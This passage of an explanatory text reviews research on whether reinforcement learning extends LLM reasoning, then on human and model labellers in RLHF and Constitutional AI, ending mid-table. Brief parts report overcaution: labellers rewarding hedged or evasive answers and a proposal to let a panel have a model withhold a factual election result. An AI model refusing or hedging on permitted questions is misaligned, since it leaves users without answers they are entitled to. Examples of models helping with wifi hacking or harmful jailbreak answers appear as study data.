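Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the comparison that most later work responds to. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and the 7, 14 and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on two collections of mathematics problems. On all six test sets, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. Another trained model led its base model by nearly 30 points on the AIME with one attempt, but lost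 that lead as the number of attempts increased.

Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those a model got right less than 5 per cent of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6, a similar result from a small sample. The pattern also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible.

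Changing the training setup made little difference. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 attempts per problem in training, up from 8, raised the pass@k curve slightly but not above the base model's. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. In one run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 kept falling. Trained models give less varied answers, which is part of the cause, but restoring some variety by sampling at a higher temperature did not close the gap with the base model.

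The paper also makes the bolder claim that every line of reasoning in the trained model was already in the base model. Its evidence is a comparison of how predictable the trained model's answers were under the base model, using a small sample of 16 answers to each of two AIME problems. Averaging predictability over tokens also makes the test easy to pass, because every token in a long answer can be fairly predictable even when the base model would practically never produce the whole answer.

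### ProRL and its retest

NVIDIA's ProRL team reached the opposite conclusion in the same year. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks for much longer than usual, and reported that it solved tasks the starting model had never solved. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned the starting model on solutions by R1, so it was not a base model.

Wu and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, retested two ProRL models on 3,404 questions, with up to 16,384 attempts on some tasks. They paid special attention to puzzles that the ProRL team had named as hard for the starting model. On a difficult version of graph colouring, where no two connected points may share a colour, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12 to 96 per cent. With 2,048 attempts, the starting model and the trained model both reached 100 per cent. By the definitions used here that is sharpening, though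 the gain is large for anyone who needs a correct answer on the first try.

On three tasks, training did seem to extend what the model could solve. The ProRL model kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts tried on one-dimensional pattern puzzles, a box-moving task and another form of graph colouring. On other tasks, the base model overtook it when both were given more attempts. When asked to count animals' legs, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent with one attempt, compared with 4 per cent for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for the base model.

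Counting question by question gives a fuller picture than comparing averages, because equal totals can hide gains and losses. Each row below compares a trained model with its own starting point:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, second version | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
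| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, but the share of questions lost varies a lot. The ProRL model no longer solved about 7 per cent of the questions its starting model had solved, compared with about 1 per cent for the two 14-billion-parameter models.

Some of these swaps are due to chance. A question that a model solves once in 8,192 attempts on average has a 37 per cent chance of going unsolved in any one batch of that size, so the solved questions would also differ between two batches from the same model. Chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't explain 48 against 175, but it could account for much of 16 against 23.

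Errors by the checker are a more awkward problem. If it wrongly accepts one bad answer in ten thousand, there is a 56 per cent chance that it will accept at least one of 8,192 bad attempts. This would tend to favour the starting model, which gives more varied answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that even rare false acceptances can matter with this many attempts.

With those caveats, Yue's pattern holds for ordinary RLVR on mathematics, and ProRL's claim holds for a few tasks. Of the 48 questions the ProRL model newly solved, 39 were outside mathematics.

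### Where practice extends a model

An obvious explanation is that pretraining covers school and competition mathematics heavily but odd puzzles hardly at all. Nobody can check this properly with a commercial model, because its training text is too large and mostly secret. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on artificial word problems. Each problem is a chain of arithmetic operations presented as a story about a zoo or a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

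The researchers first trained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with two to ten operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 examples at one of four levels of difficulty and measured pass@128. On problems with up to ten operations, GRPO at every level improved accuracy on single attempts but not pass@128. On longer problems, it consistently improved pass@128 when the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations. The base model could still sometimes solve these, so GRPO had correct attempts to reinforce. Gains reached 42 per cent, and practice at this level also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved.

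So a model can go beyond its starting point by practising on problems it can only just solve. The six-step example in the previous section described this process, and this experiment shows it in a real, though tiny, network.

The model had to learn the operations in pretraining. In another experiment, the researchers varied how often a second kind of story appeared in the pretraining text, always in its simplest two-operation form. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the new stories when their frequency was 0 or 0.1 per cent, but succeeded at 1 per cent, even on problems with twenty operations. Mid-training on problems near the model's limit, followed by reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems with the same amount of computing.

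These models are thousands of times smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on arithmetic stories, so the thresholds will not apply to commercial models. The mechanism should still apply, and it fits the older results. Yue's team tested models on material that pretraining had covered well, while some of ProRL's puzzles were closer to material that it had barely covered.

It also suggests repeatedly finding the problems at the edge of what a model can do and training it on those. Cai, Fang and colleagues tried something like this on five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Before each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They then chose a range of difficulty for the next round of GRPO, including enough solvable problems to avoid groups of attempts that all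 fail. This raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 points on average over the starting models, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5.

In each round, however, Cai, Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on teacher-written solutions to about twenty problems near or just past its limit, so it did not learn only from its own attempts. These solutions are a tiny amount of text, but they cover problems where the model's own attempts give it nothing to learn from.

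Training a model on solutions it didn't write can increase the share of problems it solves when given many attempts, even without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts $k$. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model on the same mathematics problems, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning. On Minerva, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 40.8 per cent with a single attempt, and the fine-tuned model scored 36.0. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9 per cent, the base model 63.2, and the model trained with reinforcement learning 55.2. Much of the gain from ordered practice may therefore come from the teacher's solutions.

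### Tools and long tasks

An agent that searches or runs code can learn new information partway through a task, unlike a model that answers in one go, and some tasks depend on this. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent must first look up the director and then use the name in a second search, so repeated attempts with only one search each would fail, however many it made.

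Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use a search tool on 200 questions. They then tested the starting and trained models on three sets of 100 questions, with 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching per attempt. On questions that need linked searches, the starting model solved 77 at least once and the trained model solved 81. The number rose from 82 to 86 on questions that need two separate searches, and stayed at 84 on mathematics without tools, which was not in the training. With one attempt, the two models were almost level on the linked questions, but the trained model's lead grew with more attempts, the reverse of Yue's pattern.

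The rise from 77 to 81 comes from only six questions, five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that favourable would turn up about 11 per cent of the time. Some results change even when the total doesn't, as on the mathematics questions, where the model gained three and lost three. The evidence for a difference from supervised fine-tuning is stronger. After imitating expert searches on the same 200 training questions, the model solved only 73 of the linked questions. The model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed, and the reverse was true of one.

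Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found the same thing on four other tasks, including database queries, a game of crossing a frozen lake and repeated attempts to fix code. The trained models stayed ahead of the starting model as the number of attempts grew. But their lead shrank when each attempt allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks the starting model then did better.

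To see why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and scored their next moves. The trained model chose better in only 43 per cent of situations in the lake game and 47 per cent in the coding task. When the researchers inserted a mistake first, it chose better in about two-thirds of situations. Continuing from those mistakes, it finished the lake game 51 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other version, and the coding task 38.5 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent. Training had made the model better at recovering from mistakes, but not better at every step.

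Recovering from errors matters more the longer a task is. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and can't undo an error completes a 50-step task about once in 200 tries. A second model with the same accuracy that repairs nine in ten of its errors succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. Several hundred attempts would show that the first model can complete the 50-step task. At 200 steps, it would succeed less than once in a billion tries, while the second model would succeed 13 per cent of the time. A model can therefore combine ordinary single-step skills to complete tasks that the starting model would almost never finish.

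Zhu and colleagues measured something similar on tasks in a computer terminal. The starting model assigned the trained model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. Yet the trained model gave its own successful runs a total probability roughly $10^{99}$ times as high as the starting model did. That ratio is for the runs' exact wording, and a successful run can be worded in countless ways, so it doesn't measure how much more likely success became. But it shows why checking single steps, or average predictability, can miss a large change in the probability of a whole run.

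Ordinary mathematics training still shows the older pattern. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model up to 64 attempts at each of 30 problems before and after RLVR, in a test that cost about three dollars. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That drop is a single problem, from 20 solved to 19, so it isn't evidence of a real loss. The more useful result is that the ten problems the starting model couldn't solve all stayed unsolved. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this, but noted that the ProRL recipe remained untested.

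### What changes inside the model

If training mostly redirects abilities a model already has, it might change the model only slightly, and by several measures it does. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a version trained on mathematics by GRPO. On 120 AIME problems, the base model's single-attempt score was 10.0 per cent and the trained model's was 19.3 per cent. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. Replacing about 4 per cent of tokens in this way raised the score to 18.4 per cent, which recovered nine-tenths of the gain from training.

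The trained model nearly always began "Alright, I have this problem", and making the base model start with "Alright" raised its score to 13.2 per cent. That gain looks like pure elicitation, since anyone could have put the word in the prompt. The later insertions added another 5.2 points, and fixed rules for adding words such as "Wait" did not reproduce their effect.

The same experiment rules out one simple account of sharpening, that training only makes the base model's likely answers even likelier. Power sampling does this with no reward and no training. It helped a little on an easier test but gave no consistent benefit on the AIME, so on that test the reward had supplied information about which of the model's less favoured choices were better.

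Small in number does not mean small in effect. Each inserted token becomes part of the text that the model continues from, and answers with insertions ran to about 6,200 tokens, nearly twice the base model's usual length. The mixture also kept more of the base model's variety. Given 256 attempts it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 for the fully trained model, so some of the narrowing that Yue and others observed is not a necessary price of the higher single-attempt score. (It takes two models to write each token, which makes it a diagnostic and not a practical method.)

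*Sparse but Critical* (2026) likewise reports that only a small fraction of token probabilities shift substantially, and describes swaps in both directions, including putting the base model's choices back into the trained model's answers. Verma found that, over 2,048 tokens of mathematics, half of the total change was in the 5 per cent of tokens where the model had been least certain. Some of this concentration results from how scores are converted into probabilities. Raising the internal score of a token that already has a probability of 99.9 per cent hardly changes its probability, while the same increase for a token at 50 per cent changes it a lot. Even an evenly spread change in scores would therefore look concentrated at the uncertain tokens.

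The changes that reinforcement learning makes to a model's parameters also look simple. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns holds nearly 17 million numbers. The simplest change to it, a rank-1 change, multiplies one column of numbers by one row, so about 8,000 numbers describe it. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest rank-1 part of the change that reinforcement learning had made to each matrix, scaled it up to the size of the full change and added it to the base model. On reasoning tests, the resulting models scored on average 99 per cent as high as the fully trained ones. The changes made by supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not compress in this way, and were ten to a hundred times as large.

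This agrees with the earlier finding by Thinking Machines that a small add-on can hold everything such training teaches. Keeping the change small may also protect other skills. When Verma updated all the parameters of a 14-billion-parameter model in mathematics training, the model's AIME score in long-reasoning mode fell from 45.8 to 22.2 per cent. A similar model trained through a small add-on stayed at about 47 per cent, though the two runs differed in other ways.

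Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used a sparse autoencoder to study what the changed parts do. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a short run of training mainly strengthened features in the late layers for arithmetic signs, step breaks and the markers around a formula. Strengthening those features by hand in the starting model raised its score from 5.0 to 19.2 per cent, about as high as the trained model's 17.5 per cent.

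That score counted an answer only if it was in a set format. When Du and colleagues ignored the format, the improvement was much smaller, so the short run had mostly taught the model to present answers that it could already work out. A further 2,000 steps did improve the reasoning, raising the score with format ignored from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. They also picked out 29 school problems that a related model got right only after training, but the starting model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts.

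For short runs on familiar mathematics, evidence from inside models and from pass@k both suggest that training mostly elicits and sharpens abilities the model already has. But a small change inside a model doesn't rule out that training extended what the model can do. If a model can already do every step of a long solution and fails only because it never goes back to check its work, a small change that makes it check could let it solve many new problems.

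### New mathematics in 2026

Models from the largest training pipelines now solve problems well beyond those in these experiments. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, according to "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning..." (The Decoder, May 2026). In October OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

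The answers to open problems were not in the text these models trained on, so the complete pipeline can clearly produce new results. This does not show how much reinforcement learning contributes, because the pipeline also includes pretraining, further training on selected text, solutions written by other models, and a great deal of computation while the model works on the problem. To measure the contribution of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to give the same problems to the model from before that stage, with the same tools and proof checker, and allow it a very large number of attempts.

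## What human labellers contribute

Developers ask people to judge qualities that a proof checker can't test, such as whether a letter of condolence is warm enough or whether a joke about a religion goes too far.

### What a comparison adds

Suppose a user asks whether a mole on their arm looks dangerous. A base model has been trained on thousands of replies to questions like this, and it can write a blunt one, a soothing one or one that just sends the reader to a doctor. The training text can't determine which kind of reply a particular developer should offer, because the people who wrote it weren't deciding that. A labeller who picks one reply makes that decision for that case.

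Labellers may also know things that are missing from the model's training text. A tax lawyer may notice that an answer relies on a rule that changed last month. A nurse may reject advice that sounds sensible but that no ward could follow, for reasons she has never written down. The label records only her verdict, so the reward model has to infer from many verdicts what the rejected answers had in common, and it can get this wrong. But judging an answer is faster than writing one. The nurse might reject the bad advice in a minute, while writing a good answer to the same question would take her half an hour.

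Labels also reflect the instructions given to labellers, sometimes more strongly than intended. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to reward humility about what the model did not know. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result and listed possibilities from breaking the pumpkin to obliterating it. The team suspected that labellers had favoured hedged answers and that the reward model had learned to do the same.

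### The InstructGPT labellers

OpenAI found its roughly 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked model answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI asked about cultural groups because it could not legally hire people by demographic category. It compared the candidates' flags and rankings with those of its researchers and looked for about 75 per cent agreement.

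OpenAI's written instructions asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. For instance, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer points out that she didn't. Labellers put helpfulness first when they judged answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Researchers settled hard cases in a shared chat room.

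The screened labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a second group from the same suppliers, who had not taken the screening test and agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. Carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since researchers on OpenAI's earlier summarisation project also agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

Labellers might agree 73 per cent of the time because every pair has a better answer and each labeller finds it 84 per cent of the time. They might also reach that rate by all agreeing on 45 per cent of pairs and splitting evenly on the other 55 per cent. More labels would remove the errors in the first case, but in the second the labellers disagree without anyone being wrong. InstructGPT's data doesn't show which case applies to a given pair, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor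 label most comparisons.

The contractors shared some preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split them into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time, and tested the models on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the excluded group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups used in training.

### Paid experts in 2025 and 2026

Developers now buy far more specialised judgment. Mercor, a start-up that recruits professionals to train AI models, pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million US dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about 130 dollars each. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys 400 dollars an hour. About 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from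 companies that build foundation models. Roughly two-thirds of its revenue goes to the contractors, who include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates. Both figures come from a financial document that The Information obtained and 茄子 summarised in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026).

Many labellers do more than compare answers. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science journalist John Horgan (2026) describes a recruiting email from Mercor about "generalists" who write prompts and reference answers as well as grading a model's output. Experts can also write grading criteria for a model to apply, which applies one expert's judgment to a great many answers.

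Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning that teaches models to complete tasks. This may be partly because experts are running out of corrections to make. Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers* that it has become much harder for specialists to write questions that stump the models. By the formula for information given earlier, a right-or-wrong verdict on a model that is right 99 per cent of the time carries only 0.08 bits on average. This limits what experts can add on questions with a known answer, but not on questions of taste or policy, where a stronger model is no more likely to know what the developer wants.

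Less specialised rating also continues. In 2025 The Guardian interviewed ten people who rate answers for Google's AI products, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (casilli.fr, 2025) quotes their complaints about isolation and ever tighter deadlines. A hurried labeller has less time to look things up and is more likely to accept a confident, well-written mistake. Fast Company Middle East reports that AI companies often buy data from several suppliers and compare the results. This should catch some poor work. Leaked documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) show that people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

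### Three roles for a labeller

A developer who disagrees with its labellers has to decide whether to overrule them. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that this depends on the labellers' role, which developers seldom spell out. In the *extension* model, labellers apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. In the *evidence* model, they report on something the designers want to find out, either a fact or what a community thinks. In the *authority* model, they have standing to decide, as a jury or a legislature does.

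Suppose a user asks about a line in a rap song that contains a slur. One candidate quotes the word in full and the other replaces some letters with asterisks. Of 100 labellers, 60 prefer the asterisks. Coyne's scheme would have the developer handle this dispute quite differently in each role:

| | Extension | Evidence about opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | People whose past choices match the designers' | A sample of the community, or people who know it well | A random or representative panel |
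| Question | Which answer fits company policy? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to give this answer? |
| Checking | Compare with the designers' own labels | Check the sample, and don't penalise dissent | Check that the selection was fair, and don't penalise dissent |
| The 60–40 split | Treat the disagreement as error and settle on one answer | Record 60 per cent, because the split is the finding | Apply a fair decision rule, with majority rule as the usual default |

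Under extension, the designers can overrule all 60 labellers who chose asterisks if company policy is to quote lyrics in full. Under evidence, they can do so only if they have better information about public opinion. Under authority, they can't do so without taking back the power they handed over. Coyne says this power requires two things that an ordinary contractor lacks: membership of a representative group and the developer's consent to be bound by the result.

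Evidence about facts should be treated differently from evidence about opinion. If the disputed answer gave the dose of a medicine, the developer would hire pharmacists, treat their agreement as a sign of truth and go with the majority. If eleven pharmacists are each right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 92 per cent of the time. A majority vote on the slur would discard the 40 per cent, which is part of what the developer was trying to measure.

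Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, since its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and chose contractors partly for agreeing with them. Anthropic's 2022 project on a helpful and harmless assistant is closer to evidence, because its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, object that without a strong ethical framework this approach invites inconsistency and dilutes ethical standards. Coyne's scheme provides a partial defence of Anthropic's approach, since labellers' different interpretations are useful data if their role is to show how people understand harm. However, this defence requires training to preserve those differences, which standard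 training does not do.

Unclear roles can also lower the quality of the labels. InstructGPT's contractors had to judge whether an answer was harmless without being told whether to use OpenAI's standard, their own or the public's. Coyne suggests that this kind of confusion may explain some of the disagreement among labellers. Nobody seems to have tested this, though researchers could easily do so by giving matched groups the same pairs of answers with differently worded questions and comparing how often labellers within each group agree.

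### What pooling does to disagreement

The usual reward model gives each answer a single score, with no separate record of disagreement between people. If it learns the 60–40 split over the slur correctly, the two scores differ by $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If both answers start out equally likely, the exact solution to the standard objective is a model that uses asterisks 60 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 98 per cent of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. A modest majority among labellers can therefore become almost uniform behaviour in the model, even when the reward model makes no mistake.

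With three or more answers, the reward model can also rank one answer above another that most labellers prefer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when labels depend on something missing from the reward model's input, such as who gave them, standard preference learning ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

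Suppose 60 labellers rank answer A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Points from the 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

A beats B by 60 votes to 40, and beats C by the same margin. Yet B wins the count by 140 to 120. To see why the reward model agrees with the count, set the derivative of its loss to zero. For each answer $a$ this gives

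$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

where $p(a,b)$ is the share of labellers who prefer $a$ to $b$. The left side adds up the shares of votes that the reward model predicts for $a$ against each rival, and the right side adds up the actual shares. The model only has to get each total right, and an answer with a higher total must have a higher score. Here the totals are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Fixing C's score at 0 and solving gives 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model would therefore predict that 58 per cent of labellers prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. If A and B started out equally likely, training with $\beta$ at 0.1 would make the language model give B about 21 times as often as A.

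B could be a reasonable choice. Nobody ranks it last, whereas 40 people rank A last, and a committee might well settle on B as a compromise. But the result depends on C, even though nobody ranks C first. If the model had never written C, A would have won by 60 to 40. The result also depends on how often labellers compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare either one with C, the reward model ranks A first. In a real feedback loop, the candidates come mostly from the model and change during training, so the winner can depend on what the model happened to write as well as on what people prefer.

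Borda counts also reward tactical voting. If the 60 labellers falsely claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 120 for A, 100 for C and 80 for B, so A, their first choice, wins. A contractor who labels isolated pairs for an hourly wage has little reason to try this, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might try it.

A comparison also doesn't record how strongly a labeller prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on university admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point worse for each of the 80 per cent of users who don't need it and 20 points better for each of the others. It then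 improves the answer by 3.2 points per user on average, even though 80 per cent of users prefer the answer without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone, however many it has.

Their proposed remedy is a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores, which is wide where labels conflict. They tried it on Anthropic's data, in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. The test used pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1 per cent of pairs. One version of the new model, which used the low end of each range as the score, did so in 13.4 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, compared with 68.2 per cent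 for the ordinary model. These figures cover only how reward models rank existing answers, and a chatbot trained on their scores might behave differently. The results do show that labels can conflict because developers asked labellers different questions, even if the labellers had the same values.

### Whose judgment a small pool represents

However well judgments are combined, the result can reflect only the people who made them. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a demographic survey, three-quarters were under 35. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22 per cent each, followed by American at 17 per cent. More than 96 per cent of the data was in English. The prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers, whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues said that their labellers did not represent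 everyone who would use the model or be affected by it.

Forty people chosen at random would still have been a rough guide to public opinion. Estimates from a sample that size have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, and a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population would have no member in the sample 45 per cent of the time. Mercor's pool is hundreds of times larger, but its members qualify by profession. A civil rights attorney is a good judge of a legal argument, but is no more typical of the public than anyone else on what counts as rude.

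Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also warn, without measuring the effect, that feedback training may reduce hate speech in Western settings but do much less in places with fewer resources. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, surveyed 95 papers and concluded that it was unclear how to collect feedback without bias, especially on subjective questions. All this shows whose judgments went into training, but finding out whose views the trained model expresses requires testing the model.

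How much the criticism matters depends on the labellers' role. If InstructGPT's contractors were only extending OpenAI's judgment, a representative pool would not have mattered, and critics should instead ask why OpenAI's judgment governs a product that so many people use. Coyne gives two arguments for letting designers decide some questions. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to customers, and if it makes the decisions, it can't blame anyone else for any resulting harm. Coyne also warns against developers who advertise independent labellers but select them for agreement, because responsibility then seems to pass to people who had no real say.

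For questions where the public's opinion matters, developers could recruit a panel whose members match the population. Coyne argues that variety matters more than proportion for spotting harms, because people often need to be in a particular situation to see how an answer could hurt someone in it. A proportional panel of 100 would have two members from a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population, and a majority vote would override their objections. Coyne points to "jury learning", a 2022 method that predicts each labeller's choices separately and makes the weighting visible, though the developer still has to choose which groups count and in what proportions.

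Personalised models avoid some of these votes. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can adopt the preferences of different groups. In the example with three answers, 60 people would get A and 40 would get B, so everyone would have their first choice. The admissions chatbot could ask about family income and mention the grant only to students who might qualify. Personalisation works when an answer mainly affects the person who asked for it, but it doesn't protect the target of a harassing message that someone else's model writes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that such models could still affect the wider society.

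Coyne recommends training on different kinds of questions through separate pipelines, each with its own labellers and rules. Designers would settle matters of style, people with relevant expertise would check medical doses, and community opinion would guide the handling of offensive words. A representative panel would decide whether the model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. That last choice is hard to accept, because the panel could vote for the model to withhold a fact that many users need. Coyne grants that the question has a factual answer, but thinks the decision to refuse raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

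The jailbreak results give some support to separate pipelines. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels produced a reward model that often chose harmful answers, while one trained only on the harmlessness labels chose them 3.7 per cent of the time. But this second model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer would still need both scores and a way to weigh them. Coyne leaves open whether the designers, the evidence or a panel should set those weights.

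## What model labellers contribute

In 2022 Anthropic kept paying people to compare answers for helpfulness but used a language model to compare them for harmlessness. Model labelling has since expanded, as Lambert describes, to include testing finished models and grading work against written criteria.

### Constitutional AI step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that refuses harmful requests, without collecting human labels about harm. They started with a model that RLHF had made helpful but that would also help with dangerous or abusive requests.

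They gave this model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to point out anything harmful in its answer. In its critique, the model wrote that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite its answer without the harmful content, the model advised against the hacking. The team repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time drawing one of 16 written principles at random.

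Next, the team fine-tuned a base model on the revised answers and the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. The fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate language model judged them. The judge's prompt contained the conversation, the two answers marked A and B, and one principle from a new set of 16. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team used the probabilities the judge gave to A and B as the label, so a close call could be recorded as 60–40 instead of a clear win. They trained a reward model on these labels and the human labels for helpfulness, then used it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

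| Ingredient | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts meant to draw out harm | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Principles | 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | 0 |

A principle of about twenty words can guide thousands of comparisons only because the judging model has already learned from its training text what people mean by "ethical" and "polite". Training on the labels therefore makes the assistant routinely follow a standard that the base model could already apply when asked. The written critiques probably contributed less. For large models, revisions written without a critique scored almost as well, and many critiques were inaccurate or overstated.

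In tests, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than one trained on human labels for both qualities. It also hardly ever gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". But the comparison favoured the new assistant. The human labels about harm came from an earlier project whose labellers had rewarded evasive answers, whereas Anthropic told the crowdworkers in the new tests to prefer answers that explained an objection over equally harmless ones that avoided the subject. The result therefore doesn't show that a model judges harm better than people do.

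Written principles are convenient to revise. When some versions of the assistant became too accusatory, the team rewrote the principles to discourage this, and the behaviour seemed to improve. With human labels, the same change would have meant paying for a new round of comparisons.

### Human and model labels on the same tasks

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, directly compared model labels with human ones. They trained the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in dialogue and giving harmless ones. For each task, they trained it once with existing human labels and once with labels from the largest version of PaLM 2. Human evaluators then compared the resulting models with one that had received only supervised fine-tuning. Because feedback-trained models tend to write longer answers, the team also estimated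 what each result would be if the answers were equally long.

| Measure | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
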